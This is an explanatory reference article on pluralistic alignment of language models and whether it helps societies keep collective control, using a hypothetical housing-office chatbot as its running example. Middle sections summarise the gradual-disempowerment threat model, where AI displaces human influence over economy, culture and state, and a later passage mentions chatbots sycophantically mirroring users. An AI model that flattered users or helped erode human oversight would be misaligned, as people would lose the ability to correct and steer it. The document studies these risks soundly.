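# Does pluralistic alignment help societies keep control of AI-run systems?

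## Pluralistic alignment and collective human control explained

Pluralistic alignment is research on making AI models represent the diverse values and views of the people they serve, instead of one averaged preference. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in keeping with human intentions and values. Most of it concerns large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Collective human control is a population's ability to set, enforce and later change the goals of the systems that shape its future, including its economy, state and culture. Two groups of researchers have developed these ideas largely separately. One studies what a model should do when people disagree, while the other worries that people, whether or not they agree, may lose the means to steer institutions that AI increasingly runs. The claim that a model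 built to reflect many views will also help a society stay in charge of itself connects the two subjects.

### How human ratings produce an average

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing, after which it can continue a passage in almost any voice. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and avoid harm. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare the model's answers, a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict those judgments, and developers adjust the language model until the reward model scores its answers highly.

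The raters in this procedure don't have to agree. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer a cautious answer to some moral question and 40 prefer a permissive one. A single score ranks the cautious answer higher, and a model optimised strongly enough for that score will give the cautious answer to nearly everybody. Developers usually also penalise the model for straying far from its earlier behaviour, which softens the effect. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), the roadmap paper that gave the field its vocabulary, describes RLHF as assuming that a model should fit the "average" human preference and that variation between people is noise.

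They also looked for the narrowing in practice by comparing how several models and human respondents answered multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys. They measured the distance between the two sets of answer frequencies on a scale where zero means a perfect match. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, the distance from American respondents rose from 0.37 before alignment training to 0.53 after it, and the distance from Japanese respondents rose from 0.40 to 0.55. On the survey questions, the distance rose for every pair of before-and-after versions they tested. On a personality questionnaire, the distance for OpenAI's GPT-3 fell from 0.60 to 0.44, though the researchers could not confirm what training separated the two versions and advised caution. All these models are more than two years old, so the figures are poor evidence of the size of the effect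 today.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that companies which optimise for scale, consistency and usability tend to reward one coherent pattern of responses, unless an institution commits to preserving disagreement. Averaging is still useful because a system that must choose one action needs some way of combining judgments, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. The problem arises when people mistake the combined answer for a picture of what the public thinks.

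### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three things that a pluralistic model might do, and later surveys have kept the distinction.

Under *Overton pluralism*, a model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Under *steerable pluralism*, the model faithfully adopts a value, viewpoint or group perspective when told to. Under *distributional pluralism*, it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an opinion held by 70 percent of the population, which the model would generate 70 percent of the time.

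The formal versions are short. Write M for the model, x for a question and y for an answer.

- **Overton.** Let W(x) be the set of all reasonable answers to x. The model is Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x). An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it; developers may add restrictions of their own, for instance on safety grounds.
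- **Steerable.** Let A be a set of attributes, such as a culture, a school of philosophy or a single value. The model is steerable with respect to A if, for every a in A, the output M(x, a) is consistent with a or follows from it.
- **Distributional.** Let G be a group of people. The model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to G if, for every answer y, it is as likely to give y as the members of G are.

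The equals sign in the Overton condition means that a model fails it by omitting a reasonable answer or by including an unreasonable one. The steerable condition requires more than a change of output, so a model that responds to "answer as a farmer would" with a caricature does not meet it.

Wu and Bodhwani apply all three forms to the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets. In their hypothetical city, 50 percent of people want a broad expansion, 30 percent want expansion with exemptions, and 20 percent want to keep current access. An Overton-pluralistic model sets out all three positions, regardless of their shares. A steerable model might be told to put access for people with limited mobility first. It must then explain that priority and reason coherently from it to whatever position follows, which may well be expansion with exemptions. A distributional model that answers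 the question a hundred times should argue for broad expansion about fifty times, for exemptions about thirty and for the status quo about twenty. A model that backed broad expansion every time would represent the most common opinion but omit the views of the other half of the city.

A resident who asks the Overton model once reads three positions, while one who asks the distributional model once may read only one of them and has a one in five chance of hearing the case for leaving the streets alone. Sorensen and colleagues accept that the two forms can conflict and that each suits different work. A researcher who wants to pilot a survey on simulated respondents needs to know how common each view is, but a person seeking advice is usually better served by seeing the range of views.

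A pluralistic model is measured against the views of a reference population, the group G, and the same model can succeed with one reference population and fail with another. A city's residents and daily commuters, for example, would probably answer the question about streets differently. Even with the population fixed, a model can match it overall while misrepresenting the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine a question with two options and two groups of equal size, in which 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other prefer the first option. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still produces a 50–50 split for the whole population, but it misstates each group by 60 percentage points. Their rule is that any claim of pluralism must name the people whose preferences define success.

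All three definitions describe a model's outputs. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) criticizes this, noting that every variant checks whether a set of responses contains diverse values. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) similarly finds that the literature mostly looks for technical ways to make a single AI better represent diverse views. In their roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues say they do not aim to settle to whom or what developers should align a model; they want the choice made explicit and the result measured. They leave G, A and the boundary of W(x) unspecified, so whoever has the power to train or deploy the model chooses them.

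### The gradual disempowerment argument

The second literature starts from institutions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to human influence if AI improves step by step, without a sudden takeover or a conspiracy among machines. It uses "alignment" more broadly than the researchers above, applying the word to markets and governments as well as chatbots. In this sense, a market or government is aligned to the degree that it satisfies what humans want.

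Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that the large systems people live in are currently fairly well aligned in this sense, but that nothing guarantees they will stay that way. People keep these systems aligned in two ways. Explicit control is deliberate, as when citizens vote, consumers choose what to buy or boycott a company, and workers strike. Implicit control requires no intention. Economies, cultures and states have always needed human labour and thought to function, so they have had to keep people alive, reasonably capable and more or less cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit control matters at least as much and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

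The paper treats three systems, and the dependence looks different in each.

In the economy, people are both workers and customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of gross domestic product in the United States, and the share of output paid to labour has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. People can reliably buy coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas each do their part for their own reasons, and customers have money to spend mainly because someone else needs their work. If AI does the work, money no longer flows mainly to workers, and their wants have less influence on what firms produce.

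Culture, which in the paper includes beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media, has depended on people to sustain it. Ideas that ruined the community holding them tended to disappear with it, which roughly limited the harm ideas could do. AI systems that write, select and pass on cultural material weaken this limit, because a harmful ideology would no longer need enough healthy people to sustain it.

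States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A ruler can antagonise the army only so far, and a clerk or a police officer can refuse an order. The paper offers "rentier states", which live on oil revenue or similar income and can be less responsive to their citizens, as a partial precedent for a state that depends less on its people. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies and used AI for administration and policing would resemble one. Elections might continue while politicians turned to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law says.

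So AI can weaken the explicit and implicit mechanisms at the same time. Kulveit and colleagues add that where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff did. Much of the pressure to hand decisions to AI comes from competition, because firms and states that keep people in every decision risk falling behind rivals that do not.

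According to this argument, using one social system to correct another moves the burden elsewhere. If the state taxed AI profits and paid every citizen an income, for example, citizens would have money again, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on their taxes. Paying taxes would then no longer give them a strong claim to representation. Economic power can also buy political influence and shape public opinion, so a loss of influence in one system tends to spread to the others.

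Kulveit and colleagues describe the end point of this process as disempowerment, a condition in which people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. In the milder version, people may be richer than today but have a shrinking say in what the economy is for. In the severe version, they struggle to get necessities. Kulveit and colleagues class disempowerment as an existential catastrophe because they believe it could become effectively irreversible.

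The argument rests on reasoning about incentives, supported by historical analogy. Kulveit and colleagues list measuring human influence among the tasks still to be done. Their thesis has also drawn criticism. For example, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The thesis is about structures, which is a separate matter from what may happen to one person in conversation with a chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies such conversations, calls the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe a more permanent, structural and pervasive form of disempowerment.

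### Collective human control

Judging whether a society is losing control requires a definition of control, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the writing on the subject lacks one. The paper defines an agent as in control if it can set goals that it could plausibly attain and that would not come about anyway, and can then reliably achieve them. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway, and a gambler who wins the lottery has not controlled the outcome, because the win was not reliable. An agent can be in control without directing every part, as a shepherd controls a flock through a dog without directing each sheep.

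Chin and colleagues describe humanity's control as a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine which future it lives in. Their example is the ozone layer. Scientists detected the thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, the bans took effect, and the layer gradually began to recover.

The definition of collective human control at the start of this section applies the same idea to any population and spells out its parts. In the city with the disputed streets, residents have collective control if they can decide on the car-free zone, have the decision carried out even if the transport department is reluctant, and reverse it later. The ability to reverse decisions matters most for the fears of Kulveit and colleagues, because it lets a population recover from a bad choice. A government may use AI to gain control while its citizens lose it, so anyone who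 reports that "humans remain in control" of a system should be able to say which humans.

A model's answers can therefore represent a population well even if that population has no say over the system that uses the model. So a claim about control has to state whose views enter, whether they decide anything, whether the operator can ignore them, and whether people can later withdraw the decision. Kulveit and colleagues warn that methods of aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are "not sufficient" to prevent disempowerment. Pluralistic alignment aims at more than the designers' intentions, so the warning does not directly refute it, but the reason behind the warning also applies to it. They argue that societal systems can drift away from human interests even while each AI system follows its own local specification, and giving answers as often as the residents would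 is also a local specification.

Pluralistic methods could nevertheless help with one of the possible remedies they list, which is research on AI delegates that advocate faithfully for people's interests and keep pace with automated competitors. Such a delegate would need something close to steerable pluralism, along with enough authority for the interests of the person it represents to affect the outcome.

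## Telling representation apart from control

A proposal for pluralistic AI can change what a model says, or it can change who decides what happens. Anyone judging such a proposal should settle which it does before looking at anything else. The points that a claim about control has to cover can serve as a test, in the form of four control questions:

1. Whose views enter?
2. Do they decide an outcome or only a model's words?
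3. Can the operator ignore them?
4. Can people later change or withdraw the decision?

The operator is whoever runs the system, such as a company, a ministry or a housing office. The questions are this reference's own and combine ideas from several sources. The question about whose views enter comes from the field's definitions, which require somebody to choose the population, the perspectives or the range of reasonable answers that a model should reflect. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, suggests that auditors ask whether participants have "power or only voice", and counts it as a bad sign when nobody has to respond to their objections. The questions about outcomes and the operator adapt those two points. The question about withdrawal comes from Chin and colleagues, who include the ability to reset goals in their account of control.

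A company that sells an advice chatbot does not owe its users power over anything, so a "no" to some of these questions is not in itself a problem. It becomes one when somebody claims that the product gives people control.

### A housing office with a pluralistic chatbot

A hypothetical city lets 100 flats a year to households on a waiting list of 300. Software allocates the flats by one fixed rule, longest wait first. The list includes 120 urgent cases, which are households with a serious illness or severe overcrowding, and 30 of them are among the 100 households that have waited longest. The software therefore gives 30 flats to urgent cases and 70 to other households.

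The housing office now adds a chatbot that explains the rule and discusses whether it is fair. A survey finds that 40 percent of residents want urgent cases to come first and 60 percent want to keep the order of waiting. A year later the figures have swapped, a shift of 20 points. The table shows what happens under each form of pluralism, assuming that 1,000 residents ask the chatbot about the rule each year and that those who can choose a viewpoint ask for their own.

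| Chatbot | When 40% want urgent cases first | When 60% do | Flats that go to a different household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents both positions | Presents both positions | 0 |
| Steerable | 400 residents ask for and get the case for urgent need | 600 do | 0 |
| Distributional | 400 answers favour urgent need | 600 do | 0 |

The Overton chatbot may give the same answer in both years, because each position has substantial support in both. If its developer has it report how many people hold each view, those numbers change. The distributional chatbot changes the most, if somebody updates it. Even then, its target distribution is uncertain because it rests on observations of people, as Wu and Bodhwani point out. A survey of 400 residents would have a margin of error of about five points.

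All three chatbots can work perfectly while the same 100 households get the homes. Residents' views, collected through the survey, affect only the chatbot's words. The fixed rule may still be legitimate. If an elected council adopted it and can repeal it, residents have some control through the council, but they had that control before there was a chatbot.

If the office starts sending the survey results to the director of housing every three months, the director can ignore them, and the shift in opinion guarantees no change in any allocation. If the director must also publish a reasoned reply within 30 days, they still don't have to reallocate any flats, but a refusal is now public and a councillor or newspaper can take it up.

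Now suppose residents vote each year on the order of priority, and the office must load the winning rule into the software before the next round. When support for putting urgent cases first rises from 40 to 60 percent, that rule wins and all 100 flats go to urgent cases. Thirty of those households would have received a flat under the old rule, so 70 flats go to different households. The vote would have the same effect if the office switched off the chatbot.

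The test's result depends on the size and starting point of the shift. If support had risen from 20 to 40 percent, also 20 points, the vote would have left the old order in place, although residents would have had exactly the same power. A tester who tries one shift and sees no change should therefore ask whether any shift would produce one, and how.

An allocation can also follow opinion without residents controlling it. Suppose the director voluntarily reserves a share of flats for urgent cases equal to the share of survey respondents who favour them. The shift from 40 to 60 percent then reallocates 20 flats. But residents depend on her goodwill, because she can drop the arrangement at any time without telling anyone. The operator's freedom to ignore people therefore needs a separate question.

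Withdrawal also has limits, since a later vote can restore the order of waiting but cannot take flats back from 70 families who have signed leases. Anyone who claims that people can change a decision should specify whether they can undo its effects or only change the rule for the future.

### Outcome and procedural pluralism

Mushkani, an urban researcher at the Université de Montréal, uses *outcome pluralism* to mean diversity in what a model says or what users can steer it to say. *Procedural pluralism* is the authority of affected people over a system's categories, rules, evaluation and revision. The three chatbots have outcome pluralism, and the yearly vote adds some procedural pluralism.

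The vote adds only some control, because the office decided beforehand who counts as urgent. A family fleeing violence gains nothing from a vote for "urgent cases first" if that category covers only illness and overcrowding. Mushkani calls the general problem *ontological flattening*, in which designers turn a contested idea into a fixed category or measurement, treat it as neutral, and leave the people affected with no good way to challenge it. He grants that no system can work without categories, and he accepts simplification when designers limit its scope, document their reasons, keep a record of dissent and let people appeal or revise it.

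He also separates several kinds of participation that reports often treat as one. Consultation lets people speak, while co-design gives them influence over categories or working methods. Delegated authority lets them make a defined decision. Veto or pause rights let them stop a release under stated conditions, appeal rights oblige a named person to answer, and binding review delays a decision until the review is complete. The quarterly survey in the housing example is consultation, and the vote is delegated authority over one rule. In his view, a workshop shows that organisers heard different kinds of knowledge, but it shows authority only if its results are binding or somebody has to respond to them.

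Mushkani illustrates the distinction with three of his own urban projects, two of them with colleagues. In one, residents and 30 community organisations worked for two years on images of inclusive public spaces. Participants produced 634 concepts, which workshops consolidated into six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. The resulting dataset contains 37,710 pairwise comparisons of 13,462 images. The researchers used it to tune an image generator with Direct Preference Optimization, which adjusts a model directly from pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. They chose the preferred image in each pair by majority vote, so the model learned from a single winner even where people had weighed six criteria against one another.

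Residents then compared the tuned model with the original. Mushkani's doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI* (2026), reports that 700 of their 2,100 judgments favoured the tuned model, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 were neutral. A developer could truthfully announce that the tuned model won 70 percent of the judgments that expressed a preference, even though only a third of all judgments favoured it. Mushkani argues that a city should treat the neutral answers as information, because they may reflect ambiguity, a balanced trade-off or a picture that shows too little to judge.

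The residents in this project had real influence over the categories, which is more than most pluralism research offers. Their influence afterwards is less clear, since Mushkani records long-term authority over publication, revision and use in his cases as partial or unknown.

Another project tried to predict how inclusive people would find a street. The researchers interviewed 28 people, recruited 12 focus-group raters, and collected ratings of 20 streets at three points each. They then ran the trained model on around 45,000 street-view images to produce heatmaps of Montréal. Participants linked inclusivity to activity, acceptance, safety and belonging as well as accessibility, but the model could end up measuring something closer to how attractive a street looks. Mushkani warns that images of the same street may have ended up in both the training and test data, so he does not treat the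 model's test performance as evidence that it works elsewhere. He wants the city to limit the resolution of the maps, forbid punitive uses and give community partners authority over publication.

His remaining case is a test of seven AI models that read images and text. Twelve people from seven organisations described 100 urban scenes along 30 dimensions, and the test measured how closely the models' answers matched theirs. The researcher had fixed the dimensions in advance, so participants could only fill them in. The models' average scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.31, but there is no single chance level to compare them with because the number of possible answers varies by question. On some dimensions, participants disagreed more than they would by chance, so the models had no stable answer to match.

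These cases are useful illustrations but weak evidence. They come from Mushkani's own companion papers, nobody has independently reanalysed them for this purpose, and he acknowledges that he chose them partly because they fit the theme. All three concern pictures of cities. None tested whether giving residents procedural authority changed a public decision, and Mushkani says he has no evidence yet that his audit framework improves governance. The cases do show that a project can collect many opinions while the people who gave them have little documented power over what happens next.

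### Many principals and the need for governance

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, Travis LaCroix of Durham University draws on economics to reach a similar conclusion. In economics, a *principal* delegates a task to an *agent*, who carries it out. In AI, a principal is a person or group on whose behalf a system acts. LaCroix argues that misalignment can arise in three separate ways: the system's formal objective can miss what the principals want, the principals can lack the information to check it, or different principals can want different things.

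The housing office can go wrong in each of these ways even after it introduces the vote. If the software recognises illness only from a hospital letter, it will miss sick people who have no doctor. If residents cannot inspect the software, they cannot tell whether it applied the rule they chose. If only registered voters take part, homeless applicants may have no say in a decision that affects them more than anyone.

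LaCroix's case for governance rests mainly on disagreement among principals. As the number of people whose values count rises, they share fewer preferences, until they share none or only abstractions such as justice and welfare, which are too vague for software to use in deciding who gets a flat. Somebody has to settle the trade-offs, and choosing who does so is a question about institutions. His example of what happens otherwise is predictive policing. Arrest records partly reflect where police have been, so a system trained on them sends more officers to neighbourhoods that already have many. Residents of those neighbourhoods are the most affected but have the least opportunity to correct the system.

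The argument is conceptual, and part of the conclusion follows from how LaCroix sets up the problem. If a system can only be aligned relative to some principal, we have to ask which principal. The argument also has less force where people want roughly the same thing. LaCroix's example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, which has a narrow target and few people with competing claims on it. But many people have competing claims on scarce housing, and describing their disagreement better will not end it.

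When people can't agree on values, they could instead agree on a fair procedure. LaCroix accepts that a fair procedure can reduce conflict over authority. But he objects that it fixes neither the poor measurement of illness nor the uninspectable software, and that people with more expertise or power will usually have more influence over the procedure itself. These problems are a reason to supplement the vote with inspection and appeal rather than abandon it.

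### From one city to humanity

Chin and colleagues, who consider control at different scales, say that anyone in control must be able to set and reset goals. They also need a working loop of sensing, decision and intervention, enough capacity to deal with disturbances, and subordinate parts whose goals fit the whole. A distributional model belongs to sensing. A city may learn from it what residents think, but still needs a way to decide and act. Sensing can also fail. Chin and colleagues cite a report that replacing real opinion polls with AI simulations made the results less accurate.

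A city is a coordinated group, with a council, a budget and an office where residents can complain. Humanity has no single authority, no explicit objectives and no loop that anybody designed. Its goals emerge from billions of people interacting through markets, culture and institutions. At this scale, it is unclear whom to ask whether the operator can ignore people. Chin and colleagues write that loss of control often builds up from many local acts of delegation, each of which may be rational.

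Good answers for each city do not guarantee a good answer for everyone. Suppose a thousand cities hold honest votes on their housing rules, but all apply those rules with software from the same supplier. Each city can change its own rules but can do little about a fault or a policy change at the supplier. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that, by late 2025, three companies supplied 88 percent of the market among businesses that build on language models. They argue that societies have been resilient because many institutions made different mistakes for unrelated reasons. A single model that can express a hundred viewpoints does not restore that protection, because one failure can affect all of them.

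They also argue that smaller failures are less worrying, because control exists at several levels and losing it at a low level need not mean losing it higher up. A chatbot that misrepresents residents does limited damage in a city whose council works and whose residents vote. For humanity as a whole, their suggestions include being slow to adopt goals shaped by AI, placing heavier duties on companies as they become more important, encouraging competition, and basing AI systems' values on public input. They offer these as starting points and support them with individual examples, but don't test what works.

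### What representation can still contribute

Researchers who build pluralistic models can make a strong case in reply that representation may be a precondition of control, even if it is not control itself, because no authority can deliberately act on views it does not know about. Some work already treats pluralistic alignment as a political problem. For instance, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes pluralistic and democratic alignment as a governance challenge that requires legitimate input from the people AI systems affect.

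They can also say that they seldom promised more. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists three benefits: clearer reasons for disagreement, less hidden bias, and help for users and policymakers in choosing perspectives close to their own values. It is unfair to criticise such a method for not giving residents a vote on housing.

An exception is *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), which presents a modular, updatable way of combining values as a defence against value lock-in, in which one set of values governs AI systems and can no longer realistically be changed. Easier updates remove one obstacle to changing a decision, but they do not give anyone outside the company the right to demand an update. The paper also warns that the choice of jury, questions and voting rule can affect whose values count, and that "the appearance of democratic legitimacy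 could mask unrepresentative outcomes".

Sorensen and colleagues claim in their roadmap that exposure to other views improves deliberation, and this claim has some indirect support. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared conversations with AI to deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and answers the same survey before and after. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned about three quarters to discuss a policy topic with one of six chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The others chatted about travel.

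Across 65 policy proposals, the changes in average opinion after the policy conversations correlated with the changes in four earlier deliberative polls. The travel conversations showed no such correlation. However, the polls had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the chatbot conversations left it about the same. The six chatbots were ordinary commercial models, so the experiment did not test pluralistic training. It also measured private opinion, and participants had nothing to decide together. In a smaller but more direct observation, Mushkani's thesis reports that structured deliberation among residents brought their judgments of streets closer on some criteria, though disagreement remained.

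How a chatbot behaves in conversation may matter more here than how many positions it lists. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* argues that disagreement stays visible only if the chatbot doesn't just mirror the user's opinion, can hold a different view under pressure, and lets the user see whether it changed its mind for a reason or to please the user.

The reply holds where people already have a way to influence a decision. Before the yearly vote, an Overton chatbot could explain to a resident who has waited nine years why others want urgent cases to come first, and explain her position to them. The reply also holds where an office must respond to what it hears, because the office can't respond to a view that never reaches it. It does not hold when the operator offers the chatbot in place of the vote.

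A pluralistic model might also help identify decisions that software should not make alone. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, want models to recognise when legitimate parties disagree and to pass unresolved cases to accountable people. In a pilot with 91 invented prompts and four models, only 13.7 percent of the 364 responses fully handled the conflict or ambiguity in the prompt. Counting partial successes raises the figure to 27.2 percent. The pilot was a small demonstration, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary use. A housing office that adopted the idea would also have to appoint an official with the power to change an allocation, and give applicants a way to appeal if that official did nothing.

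## Who decides which views count as reasonable

In the housing example, the Overton chatbot presents two positions because the survey offered residents two. Somebody must decide which answers are reasonable before anyone can build or test an Overton-pluralistic model. Sorensen and colleagues base their definition of reasonable on evidence and public support. They set aside questions with a correct answer, meaning one that can be conclusively verified or that the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds accept. Whoever decides which answers are reasonable therefore also decides which questions are still open.

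### How a threshold changes the answer

Suppose the housing office asks residents an open question about how the city should allocate its flats. Of those who reply, 45 percent want to keep allocating them by waiting time, 30 percent want urgent cases first, 15 percent want a lottery, 7 percent want priority for essential workers such as nurses and bus drivers, and 3 percent want the city to sell the flats and pay households an allowance. The office may require a minimum level of support before its chatbot mentions a view. The table shows how three possible thresholds affect the scores of a chatbot that always presents the three most popular views.

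| Minimum support | Views admitted | Residents whose view is left out | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 3% | 3 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| 10% | 3 | 10% | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 20% | 2 | 25% | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

Coverage is the share of reasonable views that the model presents, and validity is the share of presented views that are reasonable. Wu and Bodhwani want developers to report both, because a model could reach full coverage by listing every view it can generate.

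A coverage score means little without the threshold used to calculate it. The chatbot gives the same answer in all three rows, but the office can lift the chatbot's coverage from 75 to 100 percent by raising the threshold from 5 to 10 percent. At 20 percent, the lottery counts as an error, so a developer who trained the chatbot to improve its validity would teach it to stop mentioning lotteries.

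How the organisers group views matters as much as the threshold. If they split "urgent cases first" into illness, with 18 percent, and overcrowding, with 12 percent, neither reaches 20 percent and only allocation by order of waiting remains. If they merge the two smallest views into "other uses of the flats", the merged view has 10 percent and passes the middle threshold. Chance also matters, because in a random survey of 100 residents, a view held by 7 percent of the city will fall below a 5 percent threshold about one time in six.

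A threshold measures current support, which is the main danger for a population that wants to steer its institutions. In Gallup's polls, 4 percent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94 percent did in 2021. A chatbot with a 5 percent threshold would have left this view out in 1958. Views gain support partly by being heard, so a rule that admits only views with enough support can help keep minority views from growing. This worry is modest while people also read newspapers, join campaigns and argue at work, but it grows as more public discussion passes through AI systems. The office could reduce the danger by publishing the list of views it left out, repeating the survey on a fixed date, and letting residents petition to add a view.

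Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers could instead list the unreasonable answers and check whether a response contains any of them. This would allow a new view that no survey has recorded, unless somebody had already listed it as unreasonable. But it would also allow nonsense that nobody thought to list.

### Letting a survey decide

When a survey is used to decide which views count as reasonable, the people concerned supply the views themselves, and anyone with the data can repeat the count. But whoever picks the sample and the threshold can exclude views, and large groups can exclude the views of small ones.

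*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces OvertonBench, a test built on this principle. The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party, and gave each three of 60 questions. Fifteen questions were political, and 45 concerned everyday values, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. Participants wrote a short answer, voted on at least ten answers from other participants, and rated from 1 to 5 how well answers from eight models represented their perspective. An algorithm adapted from Polis, a system for mapping opinion in large groups, then grouped participants by how they had voted. The researchers treated each group as one viewpoint and counted it as covered if its members rated a model's answer at least 4 on average.

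The groups seem to reflect real differences, since participants approved of 85 percent of statements from their own group and 49 percent of those from outside it. On average, a model covered 39 percent of viewpoints, and all eight together covered only 69 percent. DeepSeek V3 did best overall but came last on the political questions, where OpenAI's o4-mini led. Newer models have since replaced these eight, which date from 2024 and 2025, so the study's design is now more useful than its scores.

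Under that design, nobody judges whether a view is reasonable. A view counts if the people who hold it form a group. For each question, a statistical routine sets the minimum group size at one, three or five members, whichever separates the groups most cleanly. About 60 people answered each question, so the minimum is between about 2 and 8 percent of respondents.

The minimum size for a group can greatly change a model's score, as the results for one political question, on gay conversion therapy, show. The algorithm found 13 viewpoints, and o4-mini covered five of them, which together accounted for 87 percent of the participants. The published figures imply that the other eight viewpoints had one participant each. If a viewpoint needed at least 5 percent of participants to count, all eight would disappear and o4-mini's coverage would rise from 38 to 100 percent. Poole-Dayan and colleagues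 checked whether their rankings depended on the cut-off rating of 4, and the top three models stayed the same at every cut-off from 3.6 upwards. But that check varied only how well represented a group had to feel, not how many people a group needed.

They also publish a second score that weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. On gun control, they found six viewpoints, and o4-mini covered two, one with 61 percent support and one with about 5 percent. Its unweighted score is 2/6, or 0.33, and its weighted score is 0.66. The other seven models scored zero on both. Weighting reduces the influence of tiny groups, but it restores some of the majority's advantage that Overton pluralism was meant to remove.

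The choice of population can exclude people as effectively as the choice of threshold. Suppose 60 percent of a group that makes up 5 percent of the city wants the cash allowance, and nobody else does. City-wide support is then 3 percent, so the group's majority view fails every threshold in the table. A separate window for each group would include that view. Wu and Bodhwani found only four studies of Overton pluralism that met their criteria, and all four measured it against a whole population.

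Testers can collect people's views from crowd discussions as well as surveys. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* describes a test that breaks natural crowd responses into separate claims and checks how many of them a model covers. This gives more say to people who take part in such discussions. In the test, models covered fewer views when given the user's beliefs. A resident who tells the chatbot that she has waited nine years may therefore hear less of the case for urgent need than one who tells it nothing, so a tester should try the same question with and without a stated opinion.

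### Letting experts or a model decide

Experts can admit a view that few people hold but that has good evidence behind it, and keep out a popular mistake. If a third of residents believed that the office secretly favours its own staff, an auditor could check the records. Experts help less with disputes about values, because knowing how lotteries work does not tell anyone whether a lottery is fair. Whoever appoints the panel and sets its voting rule has the power to exclude views. Suppose six of ten panellists find the lottery reasonable, four accept priority for essential workers and three accept the cash allowance. A majority rule would admit only the lottery, while a rule that requires three votes would admit all three. Sorensen and colleagues add that expert annotation may be hard to scale, which matters for a chatbot that takes questions on thousands of subjects.

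Using a model as the judge solves the problem of scale, but its influence is the easiest to miss. The model can affect the result either by writing the list of views or by checking whether an answer covers them.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge, giving it a participant's own statement and their ratings of other answers and asking it to predict the missing rating. The resulting ranking of models correlated at 0.88 with the human one, but Gemini gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet the highest score of the eight, while the participants had put it seventh. The format can also affect which views a judge can recognise. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) includes instructions for a model to sort answers into "yes", "no", "both" or "other". That suits a question with two sides, but it has no separate category for a lottery, one of the housing views.

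In reinforcement learning for Overton pluralism, a model largely writes the list of views that count as reasonable. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* starts from a dataset of social situations for which an OpenAI model generated about 218,000 relevant perspectives, which human annotators reviewed. The researchers removed duplicates with the help of other models, and had a model add perspectives until every situation had at least five. They then trained small language models with a three-part reward. An answer earns up to 1.5 points depending on how many of the listed perspectives it matches, up to 0.3 for avoiding repetition, and up to 0.2 for correct formatting.

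With this reward, an answer gets no credit for covering a perspective missing from the list, however many people hold it. The minimum of five has the opposite effect to a support threshold, because the model must find five perspectives even where people hold only two. The repetition part was necessary because, without it, the trained model wrote longer and longer answers to match more of the list.

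The results depended on who had decided which views counted as reasonable. On the researchers' own test, which uses the machine-written perspectives their models were trained on, their best 8-billion-parameter model scored 47.2 out of 100, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4, prompted to give several perspectives, scored 39.2. On an adapted version of OvertonBench, which uses a different list of views, GPT-5.4 led narrowly, by 0.441 to 0.428. The researchers acknowledge that the original dataset may favour the values of majority groups and that their models may inherit this bias.

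If the housing office used such a model, part of the power to exclude would pass to the company that made the list-writing model, probably without anyone at either organisation deciding that it should. Human review helps less than it seems to, because reviewers can spot a bad entry more easily than a missing one. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking automated judges against people, especially on perspectives unfamiliar to the judge.

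### Letting the developer decide

Developers can act faster than a survey or a panel, they are accountable for what their product does, and some limits, such as refusing to help with threats, don't require a poll. In practice, they also make the final decision unless a law overrides them, because they train the model. A company's policy staff then have the power to exclude views, and users may never learn what the policy is.

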